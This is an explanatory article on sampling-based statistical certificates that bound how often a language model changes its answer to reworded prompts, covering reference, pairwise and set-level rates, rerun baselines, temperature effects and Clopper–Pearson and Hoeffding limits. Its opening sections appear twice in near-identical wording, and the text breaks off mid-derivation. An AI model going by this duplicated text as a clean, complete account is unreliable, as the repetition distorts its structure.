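# Sampling-based certificates of how consistently a language model answers reworded prompts

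## What a consistency certificate states

A consistency certificate is a statistical bound on how often a language model changes its answer when the wording of a question changes but its meaning does not. A language model is a program that produces text in reply to a piece of input text, called the prompt. Its output depends on the exact words of the prompt, so it may give different answers to two prompts that any reader would treat as the same question.

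*GSM-Plus-BN* (2026), a test set for mathematical reasoning in Bangla, includes this school problem: A shirt needs 2 bolts of blue fiber and half as many of white. How many bolts is that altogether? The test set pairs it with a rewording that replaces bolts of fiber with "units of material" and uses one sentence instead of two. The answer is 3 either way, so a model that answers 3 to the original and 4 to the rewording has changed its answer for no good reason.

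Irrelevant text can have the same effect. In *EXCISE*, Hong, Son and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from 2024, a multiple-choice medical question, and it correctly chose smudge cells. They then added one sentence to the case history, in which the patient's aunt mentioned that her parrot has teardrop-shaped feathers, and the model switched to teardrop cells.

### How steady current models are

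The best models of late 2026 are much more consistent than earlier ones, but they still make mistakes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models, all released since July 2026, on 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. On a single try, the five best models got 96% to 98% right. Kelly and colleagues then asked how often a model would be right every time over four related prompts, with four tries at each. On that measure, the same five models averaged 86%, with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 92% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 80.5%.

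Some of that drop is arithmetic, since sixteen tries give a model sixteen chances to fail. If every try failed independently about 3% of the time, only 60% of the sixteen-try runs would have no failures. The models did much better than that because their failures cluster on particular prompts. In one group of four spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same prompt, which produced 78 wrong answers in 108 tries. The other three prompts produced 11 wrong answers in total.

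How far this bears on rewording depends on how Kelly and colleagues made their variants, which I would call related questions rather than paraphrases. They made each group by editing one question, renaming things, reordering clauses or altering the picture. The edits had to keep the skill and difficulty the same but could change the answer. For example, one group asks for the color of the second letter of every word in a text, then of the third letter of every word on a neon sign, then of every vowel in a phrase.

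## What a consistency certificate states

A consistency certificate is a statistical bound on how often a language model changes its answer when a question is reworded but keeps its meaning. A language model is a program that takes in text, called the prompt, and produces more text in reply. Its output depends on the exact words of the prompt, so two prompts that any reader would treat as the same question can get different answers.

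*GSM-Plus-BN* (2026), a test set for mathematical reasoning in Bangla, includes a school problem about a shirt that needs 2 bolts of blue fiber and half as many of white. The task is to find the total number of bolts. The test set pairs this problem with a rewording with the same meaning, which replaces "bolts of fiber" with "units of material" and uses one sentence instead of two. The correct answer to both versions is 3, so a model that answers 3 to the original and 4 to the rewording has changed its answer for no good reason.

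Irrelevant text can have the same effect. In *EXCISE*, Hong, Son and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from 2024, a multiple-choice medical question, and it correctly chose smudge cells. When they added one sentence to the case history saying that the patient's aunt had mentioned that her parrot has teardrop-shaped feathers, the model switched its answer to teardrop cells.

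### How steady current models are

The best models of late 2026 are more consistent than earlier ones, but they still make mistakes. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models, all released since July 2026, on 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. The researchers also estimated how often a model would be right on all four tries at each of four related prompts. On that measure the same five models averaged 86%, with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 92% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 80.5%.

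Some of that drop is expected, because sixteen tries give sixteen chances to fail. If each try failed independently about 3% of the time, only about 60% of the sixteen-try runs would have no failures. The models did much better than that because their failures cluster on particular prompts. In one group of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same prompt. That prompt produced 78 wrong answers in 108 tries, while the other three prompts in the group produced 11 in total.

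How far this applies to rewording depends on how the variants were made. Kelly and colleagues started each group from one question and edited it by renaming things, reordering clauses or altering the picture. The edits had to preserve the skill tested and the difficulty, but not necessarily the answer. One group asks for the color of the second letter of every word in a text, then of the third letter of every word on a neon sign, then of every vowel in a phrase, so its variants are related questions more than paraphrases. Kelly and colleagues also kept a variant only if at least one model on a panel of seven got it wrong at least once, so the 86% was measured on questions selected because models had failed them. Everyday rewordings would presumably lower scores less. Pictures also account for much of the difficulty. On groups without images, the nine best models scored between 83% and 97%.

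The 86% also combines the effects of rewording and chance. Most models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next, and the sixteen-try score counts that error the same way as one caused by an edit. Kelly and colleagues ran every prompt six times. Averaged over the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model failed all six times, and half from prompts that it failed only sometimes.

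In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) switched off the random choice of words, so that a changed answer had to come from changed wording. They used paraphrases that had passed two automatic checks for sameness of meaning. Their 13 models are older, with GPT-4.1 among the strongest. When GPT-4.1 answered SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the verdict on the original wording differed from the majority verdict across all wordings for 14% of the questions. For 30%, the wordings of a single question did not all get the same verdict. GPT-4.1's overall score was still nearly the same with the original wordings (38.3%) as by majority verdict (38.4%), because gains and losses cancelled out.

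Faulty paraphrases probably explain part of such figures. On a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-4.1's original verdict differed from the majority verdict for 3.1% of questions. When Faghih and colleagues kept only the paraphrases that GPT-5 also accepted as equivalent, the figure fell to 2.0%.

### From one question to a bound

All of these are measurements on a fixed collection of prompts, whereas a certificate covers prompts that nobody has tried yet. *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a paper on demographic bias, describes a certificate as high-confidence bounds on a probability over a distribution of prompts. The same form works for consistency. The general procedure, given in *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025), is to draw prompts at random, count the responses with the property of interest, and turn the count into a bound.

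To get a certificate for the shirt problem, a tester first specifies the *target model*, the language model being tested, including its exact version, its settings and any standing instructions. A later version is a different target model and needs its own certificate.

The next item is the *reference answer*, a fixed answer that the tester compares with all the others. Here it is 3, the model's reply to the original wording. The tester has to choose it before looking at the other replies, because choosing it afterwards to make the model look as consistent as possible would bias the count.

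The tester then needs *variants*. A variant is a reworded prompt, or a prompt with text inserted, that should leave the answer unchanged. A *generator* draws the variants at random. It may be a simple program that swaps synonyms, or another language model instructed to paraphrase. Some variants are more likely to be drawn than others, and these probabilities form the *variant distribution*. The tester only has to be able to draw from this distribution and doesn't have to write it down, which would be impractical when the generator is a language model because there are too many possible paraphrases to list.

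The certificate holds only for the distribution of rewordings that was sampled. If the generator only swaps synonyms, the certificate supports no conclusion about spelling mistakes. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) appropriately claims robustness to the rewrites it tested, not to arbitrary rewording. Gemini 3.8 Flash reworded 285 prompts for the paper, and 262 of the rewordings passed a check by two other models.

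The bound also requires *independent draws*, meaning that every variant is drawn from the same unchanging distribution and no draw affects another. Independent draws can still be similar or even identical. Draws are not independent if, for example, a tester asks a language model for fifty rewordings at once and the model makes each one differ from those before it. Discarding variants that the target model handles well causes a different problem, because the remaining variants no longer come from the distribution the tester set out to study. For a similar reason, the variants in *Humanity's First Exam* could not support a certificate about ordinary rewordings, since Kelly and colleagues filtered them by whether models failed.

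The tester then gives each variant to the target model and collects the answers. A *judge* decides whether each answer agrees with the reference answer. For the shirt problem, a rule that looks for a final answer of 3, in digits or in words, is almost sufficient. Longer answers need a more flexible judge, often another language model. *Humanity's First Exam* used Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The *inconsistency rate* is the probability, under the variant distribution, that the target model's answer counts as changed. If the model samples its answers at random, the rate includes changes caused by that randomness. A tester who wants to measure only the effect of wording must turn off random sampling, as Faghih and colleagues did.

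Suppose the tester draws 300 paraphrases independently and the judge finds 6 changed answers, an observed share of 2%. The true inconsistency rate is still unknown, because other rates could easily have produced the same count. Exactly 6 changes would turn up in about 16% of such samples if the true rate were 2%, in 9% if it were 3%, and in 5% if it were 1%. So the tester cannot report 2% as the true rate, or promise that the true rate is no higher.

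The tester can compute a bound somewhat above 2%, usually by a method that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, and attach a confidence level to it. The *certificate* consists of this bound, its confidence level and everything else the bound depends on: the target model, the question, the reference answer, the generator, the judge and the number of draws. If the certificate omits the generator, for instance, the reader cannot tell what the percentage is a percentage of.

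### What the confidence level covers

The *confidence level* is the minimum share of repeated certifications in which the stated bound would be true. Suppose a thousand testers certify the same model on the same question with the same generator. Each draws 300 fresh paraphrases, gets a slightly different count of inconsistent answers and computes a bound at the 95% level. On average, at least 950 testers will get a bound that lies above the inconsistency rate. The others, at most 50 on average, will get a bound that is too low because their paraphrases happened to produce unusually few inconsistent answers, and they will not be able to tell this from their own data.

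The 95% describes the procedure that produces the bound. It is not the probability that a bound already computed is true, though common phrasing invites that reading. For example, *Lumos* (Chaudhary et al.) states that the interval contains the true probability with probability 1 − δ, where δ is the accepted risk of error. This is correct before a sample is drawn. Afterward, the bound and the true rate are both fixed numbers, so the bound is either true or false.

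Suppose a tester knows from a complete count that the true rate is 10%, and a lucky sample then yields a 95% bound of 9%. The method was sound and the confidence level was correct, but the probability that this bound is true is zero. To assign a probability to a particular bound, a tester would need beliefs about the rate from outside the sample, and the methods behind these certificates don't use any.

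The tester chooses the confidence level. More draws tighten the bound at that level but do not raise the level itself. Some risk of a false bound remains however many draws the tester takes. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) lists this limitation for bounds of the same type on harmful outputs.

The remaining 5% covers only bad luck in the draws. If the judge wrongly accepts changed answers, or if the generator produces only slight rewordings, every repetition of the procedure would have the same fault. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) makes this point about a related kind of certificate, where a badly calibrated paraphraser can make the certified number correct "but materially misleading".

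### Benchmark scores and searches for failures

A benchmark score averages correctness over many questions, usually with one wording each, whereas the shirt certificate covers one question in many wordings and counts changes in the answer rather than errors. Like certificates, the benchmark scores Kelly and colleagues report come with error margins, but those margins describe how much a score might move with a different selection of question groups. They don't limit how often a given model will change its answer to a given question.

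Average accuracy can also stay nearly the same while individual answers change. *SecJev* (2026), a paper on decision models for computer security, reports a test of this with 1,400 paraphrased questions. Paraphrasing lowered one model's accuracy from 95% to 89% on one task and raised it from 88% to 95% on another, and across all tasks the model got just one fewer answer right. Across four model sizes, between 95% and 98% of the answers stayed the same under paraphrase. Some of those were "stable mistakes", since a consistent answer can still be wrong. For example, a model that answered 4 to every wording of the shirt problem would be perfectly consistent and always wrong.

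Someone searching for failures wants a variant that breaks the model and can pick the most damaging one available. Hong and colleagues built their medical test set this way. They had a language model write eight distracting sentences for every wrong option of every question, then kept the sentence that pushed that model hardest toward a wrong answer. Nine open models lost roughly 20 to 30 percentage points of accuracy on this set. The same models lost 7 to 13 points on an earlier set that used the same two types of distractor without this selection. Neither set is a random draw from real case histories, so neither result estimates how often a stray remark in a real case history would mislead a model.

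If a search finds one variant that the model answers inconsistently, and the generator could have produced that variant, then the inconsistency rate is above zero. The find doesn't show how far above. A search that finds nothing is even harder to interpret, since a better searcher might have succeeded. Chaudhary and colleagues argue in *Lumos* that isolated failures are inevitable when the space of possible prompts is so large, and that practical certification therefore has to address how often failures occur.

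A certificate can be true even when a damaging variant exists. One of the shirt paraphrases may make the model fail every time but have only a one-in-a-million chance of being drawn. Three hundred draws will almost certainly miss it, and a bound of a few percent can hold despite it. Ruling it out would require a worst-case proof that no variant in a defined set changes the answer.

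## Choosing which kind of inconsistency to count

The certificate for the shirt problem compares every answer with one reference answer. A tester could also compare the answers to two random variants, or check whether all the variants in a batch get the same answer. These counts can give very different percentages for the same model and question, so a certificate has to specify which one it bounds.

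### Three rates from the same answers

Suppose that a random variant of some question gets answer A with probability 90% and answer B with probability 10%.

| What the tester counts | Formula | Result for 90% A, 10% B |
|---|---|---|
| One variant's answer differs from the reference answer r | 1 − p(r) | 10% if r is A, 90% if r is B |
| Two random variants get different answers | 1 − Σ p(a)² | 18% |
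| k random variants do not all get the same answer | 1 − Σ p(a)ᵏ | about 65% for k = 10 |

Here p(a) is the probability that a random variant gets answer a, and Σ means a sum over all possible answers. The squares appear because two independent variants both get A with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and both get B with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so they disagree with probability 0.18. Ten variants all get A with probability 0.9¹⁰, about 0.35, and the probability that all ten get B is negligible. The formulas assume that the judge sorts answers into clear groups without errors.

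The reference rate suits a company that has checked one answer and wants to know how often customers who word the question differently will get a different answer. The pairwise rate treats all wordings equally and measures how often two customers with the same question would get different answers. The set-level rate suits cases where all the answers must match, such as when a program submits the same question at ten points in a long document.

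A set-level rate means little without k. If the model has any chance of giving a second answer, the rate climbs toward 100% as k grows. Faghih and colleagues found a set-level rate of 30% for GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA, but their sets vary in size. On their school mathematics problems, an average of 8.4 paraphrases per question passed the standard checks, but only 4.4 passed the strictest one. A model has fewer chances to give different answers in a smaller set, so it should look steadier under the strict check even if its answers are no more stable.

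The 90% in the table is correct. If the model happened to answer B to the original wording, it gave an answer that is unusual for it, and rewording usually changes that answer. But a tester may prefer to use the model's most common answer as the reference, as Flouro and Chadwick (2026) do in *Hallucinations Live in Variance*. Their measure, paraphrase consistency at k (PC@k), is the share of k paraphrases that get the most common answer when random word choice is switched off. They asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, for the largest planet in ten different wordings. It scored 0.2, with answers that included Jupiter, Neptune and Saturn. A compressed version scored 0.6 because it answered "the sun" six times.

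PC@k describes a sample fairly, but as an estimate it tends to overstate the model's consistency. If A and B each have a probability of 50%, ten paraphrases usually don't split five to five, so the average PC@10 is 62%. A certificate also needs a reference answer fixed before the count, and the most common answer is known only afterward. A tester can instead find the most common answer in a small first batch, fix it as the reference, and count the answers that differ from it in a fresh batch.

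A bound on the reference rate also limits the other two rates. If at most a fraction e of variants depart from the reference answer, two random variants both give that answer with probability at least (1 − e)². The pairwise rate is therefore at most 1 − (1 − e)², and the set-level rate for sets of k variants is at most 1 − (1 − e)ᵏ. A certified bound of 4% on the reference rate limits the pairwise rate to 7.8% and the rate for sets of ten to about 34%. The conversion doesn't work in reverse, because a model can give the same answer to most pairs of variants and still almost never repeat an unusual reference answer.

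The tester also has to decide which answers count as the same. Faghih and colleagues calculated their mathematics figures twice, once with only the labels "correct" and "incorrect", and once with each wrong number as its own label. A model that gives two different wrong answers to the shirt problem, such as 4 for one wording and 5 for another, is consistent under the first method but not the second. The stronger models looked more consistent under the first method.

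Accuracy scores can reveal a large inconsistency, but they can't rule one out. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) moved the task instruction away from the text it referred to. Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy at sorting news articles fell to 28%, from an average of 75% with three other versions of the prompt. At least 47% of the answers must therefore have changed between the moved version and at least one of the others.

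### Why the pairs in a sample are not independent

Three hundred answers form 44,850 pairs, but the pairs are not independent tests because each answer belongs to 299 of them. One differing answer in an otherwise unanimous sample therefore creates 299 disagreements.

A sample with 270 As and 30 Bs has 8,100 disagreeing pairs, or 18.1%. If the sample's 44,850 pairs were independent tests, the standard error (the typical distance between an estimate and the truth) would be about 0.2 percentage points, but it is actually about 2.8 points. A tester who fed the pair counts into the Clopper–Pearson formula would therefore get a bound far too tight to hold at the stated confidence level.

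The simplest remedy is to use each answer only once. Before looking at any answers, the tester pairs the first variant with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on. This gives 150 independent pairs, so the usual binomial bound applies again. The standard error rises only from 2.8 to 3.1 percentage points. If 27 of the 150 pairs disagree, the 95% upper bound on the disagreement rate is about 24%.

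The alternative is to keep all the pairs and use a bound designed for their average, which statisticians call a U-statistic. Wassily Hoeffding showed in 1963 that his inequality for averages of n/2 independent values also covers a U-statistic computed from n values. This works because the all-pairs average equals the average of the disjoint-pair estimates over every way of pairing up the sample. For 300 answers and 95% confidence, the inequality adds √(ln 20 / 300), or 10 percentage points, which gives an upper bound of about 28%. That is worse than the 24% from disjoint pairs because, unlike sharper bounds for U-statistics, this inequality doesn't account for the fact that rare disagreements vary less.

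Faghih and colleagues compute a pairwise disagreement rate for each question by inserting the observed answer shares into 1 − Σ p(a)². This in effect includes pairs that match a paraphrase with itself, and those pairs always agree. With nine wordings per question, the formula therefore underestimates the rate for fresh paraphrases by one ninth on average. Counting only pairs of different draws removes the bias.

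### Separating wording from chance

When a model samples its answers, some would change even if the prompt stayed the same. The *rerun baseline* is how often answers disagree when the tester repeats an identical prompt. Without it, the tester can't tell how much of a pairwise rate comes from rewording.

If variant v gets answer a with probability p_v(a), two runs of that variant disagree with probability 1 − Σ p_v(a)². Averaging this over the variants gives the rerun baseline. The excess due to wording is the pairwise rate minus this baseline. It equals the variance of p_v(a) across wordings, summed over all answers, so it is never negative, and it is zero only if each answer has the same probability under practically every wording.

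The 90/10 example could come from two different kinds of model. One model might answer A with 90% probability whatever the wording, so its pairwise rate and rerun baseline are both 18%. Another might always answer A to nine tenths of the wordings and always answer B to the rest. Its pairwise rate is also 18%, but its rerun baseline is zero, so the whole 18% comes from wording. With one run per variant, the data can't distinguish these two models.

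If a study runs each prompt only once, we therefore can't attribute all the variation in its results to wording. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (*Brittlebench*, 2026) altered benchmark questions with typos, extra spaces, paraphrases and similar edits, and found that within-question variation made up as much as half of the variance in a model's correctness. Because they ran each prompt once, they correctly describe this figure as an upper bound on what the edits alone contribute.

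The size of the random part depends on the task and on what the tester measures. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (Haase and Gonnermann-Müller, 2026) splits the variance in creative answers between prompts, models and repeated sampling. The prompt accounted for 36% of the variance in originality, and repeated sampling for 11%. For fluency, the figures were 4% and 34%. The prompts were meant to steer the model, so these figures don't apply to paraphrases, but they show that a rerun baseline from one task can't be used for another.

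A tester can certify the excess directly by collecting answers in blocks of three. For each block, the tester draws two new variants and runs the target model twice on the first and once on the second. The tester scores the block by starting at 0, adding 1 if the first answer to the first variant disagrees with the answer to the second, and subtracting 1 if the two answers to the first variant disagree. The average score estimates the excess, and because the blocks are independent, a bound for averages of independent values applies.

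The reruns need to cover the same variants as the paraphrase comparison. If the tester repeats only the original wording, and the model's answers to it are unusually consistent or inconsistent, the difference between the two rates no longer measures the effect of wording and can even be negative.

### What temperature zero removes

Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each word. *M-GATE* (2026) explains that at zero, the model always picks its highest-scoring next word. The variation that remains comes mostly from cases where two words score almost the same, but a small early difference can still grow over a long chain of reasoning. Some reasoning models don't accept a temperature of zero, so a rerun baseline is the only option for them.

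The remaining variation comes from how servers run models. A server processes requests from many users in batches, and the batch can slightly alter the computed scores. *GYROval* (2026) cites a test in which Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, sent one prompt to a large open model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different outputs. When the lab switched to software whose results don't depend on the batch, all 1,000 outputs were identical. Users of a commercial model usually can't make that switch, and Anthropic warns in its documentation that identical inputs may produce different outputs even at temperature zero.

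Outputs with different text can still give the same answer. In *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote between 6 and 11 distinct versions of the same program in each experiment at temperature zero. The versions differed in things like variable names and comments, but all of them worked correctly. The rerun baseline would therefore be zero if the judge ran the code, and much higher if it compared the text.

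Setting the temperature to zero also changes what is being measured. Suppose a question has a one-word answer, A or B, and half the wordings give A a 51% chance while the other half give it 49%. With random sampling, wording hardly matters: two random wordings disagree only 0.02 percentage points more often than two runs of the same wording. At temperature zero, each wording always produces its more likely answer, so two random wordings disagree half the time, entirely because of wording. *GYROval* reports a related effect in a true/false example, where lowering the temperature from one to zero tripled the variance of the estimate.

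A model can also be less consistent when its answers are sampled than at temperature zero. If every wording gives A a 60% chance, the model always answers A at temperature zero, but two sampled answers disagree 48% of the time. The tester should therefore normally use the temperature at which the model will be deployed.

### Two studies that compare paraphrases with reruns

In *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (2026), Jack, Lehman and colleagues at a company called Unusual tested whether an AI assistant recommends the same brands when a buyer rewords a request. They wrote about five alternative versions of each of about 20 requests, such as one for the best CRM (software for managing customer relationships). GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered each version 20 times with web search on, for a total of about 6,000 runs. For the rerun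 baseline, the models answered 50 unchanged prompts 30 times each in four model setups, for another 6,000 runs.

The score was the number of brands that appear on both of two lists, divided by the number that appear on either. Two runs of the same prompt scored between 0.50 and 0.61 on average, depending on the model and its reasoning effort. Two cosmetic rewordings, such as "best CRM" and "top CRM", scored 0.288, with a 95% interval from 0.215 to 0.361. More reasoning effort changed the paraphrase score by no more than 0.05. A second group of rewordings scored 0.135, but it included changes such as adding a country or a company size. Those changes can reasonably call for different brands, so they are not the kind of variant a consistency certificate should cover.

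The gap for cosmetic rewordings is large enough that I find it hard to doubt that wording has a real effect, but the exact size of the gap is less certain because the rerun baseline came from a separate set of prompts. Jack and colleagues accounted for the dependence between pairs by repeatedly resampling whole groups of related prompts to compute their interval. This is a sensible approximation, but with about 20 starting requests it lacks the guarantee of a certificate. Their score is also a matter of degree, so to certify it a tester would have to either set a threshold, such as "the lists share at least half their brands", or use a bound for the average of a score between 0 and 1.

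Maiti and Chowdhury (2026), in *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, reworded the instructions but kept the articles the same. Eight open models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters sorted 4,000 short news articles into four categories and returned the result in JSON. Each model was given one basic instruction and three paraphrases of it, three times each, at a temperature of 0.2.

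Maiti and Chowdhury's two figures for category labels can't be compared directly. The rerun figure is the share of articles for which all three runs agreed, while the paraphrase figure compares two outputs at a time. For Mistral-7B, all three reruns agreed on 95.2% of articles. When three runs don't all agree, either two or three of the three possible pairs disagree, so the pairwise rerun disagreement must be between 3.2% and 4.8%. The paraphrases disagreed with the basic instruction on 7.2% to 9.2% of articles, so rewording added some disagreement. For Falcon3-7B, the same calculation gives 4.1% to 6.2% for reruns, compared with 4.3% to 4.9% for paraphrases, so rewording added no visible disagreement. These comparisons assume that Maiti and Chowdhury treated outputs without a readable label the same way in both cases, but their results for some models suggest that they may have been stricter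 with the reruns.

Formatting was much less stable than the labels. With the basic instruction, 98.6% of Qwen2.5-7B's outputs contained readable JSON. With two of the paraphrases, the share fell to about 31%, even though the category labels still matched in about 94% to 95% of cases. Chance can't explain that drop, since 98.4% of articles were consistent in this respect across the three reruns of the basic instruction. If another program has to read the output, a certificate that counts only changed labels would miss the main problem. The study used just three hand-written paraphrases, so it can't provide a certificate, but it does show that the choice of which event to count can matter more than the choice of model.

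### Testing whether one particular edit matters

Researchers often look for bias with counterfactual prompting, in which they change one detail of a prompt, such as a patient's gender, and count how many answers change. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) point out in *Compared to What?* that any such edit also changes the wording, so they compare it with a paraphrase that changes about the same share of the text. On 919 medical exam questions where gender should not affect the answer, swapping the patient's gender changed 14.9% of an 8-billion-parameter model's answers. Paraphrasing one sentence changed 14.1%, and the difference was not statistically significant. For a 70-billion-parameter model the figures were 7.4% and 6.0%, a small difference that was significant at the 5% level.

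They then repeated an earlier study of medical advice, using 100 patient descriptions, three yes-or-no questions, four types of edit and two Llama models. Here they compared the edits with two baselines, reruns of the original prompt and matched paraphrases. Of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 showed more change than the reruns, but only 2 of those 14 also showed significantly more change than the paraphrases. Yang and colleagues caution that the two tests use different statistics, so the change of baseline may not explain the whole drop. Still, with only the rerun baseline, they would probably have reported several effects of gender and style that any rewording could have produced.

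A paraphrase that accidentally changes the meaning raises this method's baseline, which can hide real effects. The method still detects effects when they are strong or the sample is large. When Yang and colleagues asked whether the patient was male, swapping the gender changed 87% of the smaller model's answers. On 4,472 short biographies, changing the person's gender to female made Qwen3-32B lean measurably less toward "professor" and more toward "nurse", though the share of answers that changed was less than one percentage point higher than with a paraphrase.

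They also paraphrased the patient descriptions, changing 5% to 60% of the text, and for one of the three questions the share of changed answers rose from 6% to 14% over that range. A tester can therefore get a lower inconsistency rate on a certificate by using a generator that makes smaller edits.

In *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) also test one specific edit, but against reruns of the original prompt. The target model answers the original and the edited prompt k times each. An embedding model turns each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, which gives a similarity score for any two answers. The test measures how much the scores for pairs of answers to the original prompt differ from the scores for pairs with one answer to each prompt.

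To check whether that distance could be due to chance, the test pools all 2k answers, then repeatedly splits them at random into two new groups and recomputes the distance. If the edit has no effect, the real grouping should look like any other random split. The p-value is essentially the share of random splits with a distance at least as large as the real one. Rauba and colleagues shuffle the answers rather than the similarity scores because scores that share an answer are correlated. Pairs in a certificate have the same problem.

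They tried this with role instructions such as "Act as a doctor" before a healthcare question. None of the four medical roles changed GPT-4's answers significantly. Of the four unrelated roles, comedian and conference reviewer did, but robot from the future and child did not.

A significant result means that the edit shifted the answers in some way that the similarity score can detect. It doesn't measure how often a user would get a different answer, and with enough runs even a trivial shift becomes significant. A non-significant result is weak evidence of consistency, because almost any model will produce one if there are too few runs. Assurance that a model is consistent requires an upper bound on how often its answers change, which this test doesn't provide. The test is more useful for finding out whether a particular change, such as a new standing instruction, has had any effect.

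### When to count the total and when to count the excess

A user who relies on a single answer should care about total disagreement. If a patient gets different advice on Tuesday than on Monday, the effect on the patient is the same whether the rewording or the model's random sampling caused the change. The ordinary inconsistency rate includes both causes when it is measured at the settings used in deployment. Total disagreement also matters when comparing gender swaps with paraphrases. If each changes one answer in seven, the finding that gender swaps are no worse than paraphrases offers a hospital little reassurance.

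The excess can also make a bad model look good. A model that picks A or B by coin flip has a pairwise rate of 50% and an excess of zero. Yang and colleagues found a mild form of this when they swapped the patient's gender and asked whether the patient could manage the problem at home. The two Llama models' answers shifted by almost the same amount, but the shift was significant only for the larger model, because its answers varied less than half as much across reruns.

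The excess is the right quantity for someone who wants to know the cause of the disagreement, usually to fix it. If reruns account for most of the disagreement, a lower temperature or a majority vote over several runs may help. If wording accounts for most of it, voting over reruns of the same prompt won't help much, because the model will tend to repeat the answer that goes with that wording, but voting across several paraphrases might. A developer who has trained a model to ignore differences in wording should also look at the excess, since the total could fall just because the new version is less random.

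## Bounds from a fixed number of samples

Two standard methods turn the count for the shirt problem, 6 changed answers in 300 draws, into an upper limit on the inconsistency rate p. The Clopper–Pearson method uses the exact probability of each possible count, and Hoeffding's inequality uses only the fact that every result lies between 0 and 1. Both require independent draws, and the tester must choose the number of draws before seeing any results. A tester who wants to stop early needs the bounds in the next section.

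### The Clopper–Pearson limit

If each draw independently has the same probability p of a changed answer, the number of changes in n draws follows a binomial distribution. The chance of exactly k changes is C(n,k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose which k draws changed. Summing this for k = 0 to 6 gives the chance of seeing 6 changes or fewer. With 300 draws, that chance is 20% if the true rate p is 3%, 4.3% if it is 4%, and 0.7% if it is 5%.

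The tester rules out every rate that would give such a low count less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that survives is about 3.9%, and this is the one-sided 95% upper limit. In general, for x changes and an accepted risk α, the limit is the value of p that solves

Σₖ₌₀ˣ C(n,k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = α.

Software usually finds the solution from the beta distribution, a standard family of distributions on the range from 0 to 1. Here the limit is the 95th percentile of the beta distribution with parameters x + 1 = 7 and n − x = 294. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) gives the two-sided version, which splits the 5% risk between a lower and an upper limit. For the same data, those limits are 0.7% and 4.3%. A certificate only needs the upper limit, so the tester can assign the whole 5% risk to it, but anyone comparing two certificates should check that both do this.

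To see why the confidence level holds, suppose the true rate is 3%. The limit falls below 3% only if the count of changes is so small that a 3% rate would produce that count, or a smaller one, less than 5% of the time. Three or fewer changes occur in 2.0% of samples and four or fewer in 5.2%, so the limit is too low only when there are three changes or fewer. It is therefore correct in 98% of samples, above the promised 95%. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) uses the same argument, for lower limits, to prove that the guarantee holds for every sample size and every true rate.

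There is extra confidence because counts are whole numbers, so the risk usually can't be made exactly 5%. Chaudhary and colleagues chose Clopper–Pearson for their bias certificates because its actual confidence is at least the stated level.

### When no answers change

If none of the n answers change, the equation reduces to (1 − p)ⁿ = α, so the limit is 1 − α^(1/n). For 300 draws and 95% confidence, that is 0.99%. This is the lowest limit 300 draws can give, so if the true rate is below it, the stated limit is always correct.

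The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so the limit is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Drug regulators use it for side effects that never appeared in trials, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

Solving for n shows that establishing a chosen limit p₀ takes ln α / ln(1 − p₀) draws, rounded up. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) applies this to a cancer drug that causes hearing loss in up to 31% of patients. If seven patients also receive a protective treatment and none lose hearing, the rate with the treatment is below 31% at 90% confidence.

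| Limit to establish | Draws needed, no changes, 95% | Draws needed, one change, 95% | Draws needed, no changes, 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 47,437 | 46,050 |

Reducing the limit tenfold requires about ten times as many draws, while raising the confidence from 95% to 99% requires only about 1.5 times as many.

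The sample sizes in the table are minimums, and a tester who uses them will often fail to get the certificate even if the model's true rate of changed answers is low enough to qualify. If the true rate is 0.5%, all 299 answers agree only 22% of the time, and even at 0.1% they all agree only 74% of the time. It is safer to choose a sample size that allows for a few changed answers.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gets the same figure of 299 for tests of harmful outputs, and also calculates how little evidence a test with no harmful outputs gives about rarer events. If 520 prompts produce no harmful output, the odds that the harm rate is 0.1% rather than 0.05% fall only to 0.77 times their previous value. The same arithmetic applies to changed answers.

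A single disagreeing answer can also raise the limit substantially. If the first 300 answers agree and the 301st doesn't, the limit jumps from 1.0% to 1.6%. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* shows similar jumps in limits on harmful outputs.

### Hoeffding's limit

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the observed share of changes is likely to fall below the true rate. Let Xᵢ be 1 if answer i changed and 0 if it didn't, and let S be the sum of the shortfalls p − Xᵢ. The observed share is at least ε below the true rate exactly when S is at least nε. The derivation takes five steps:

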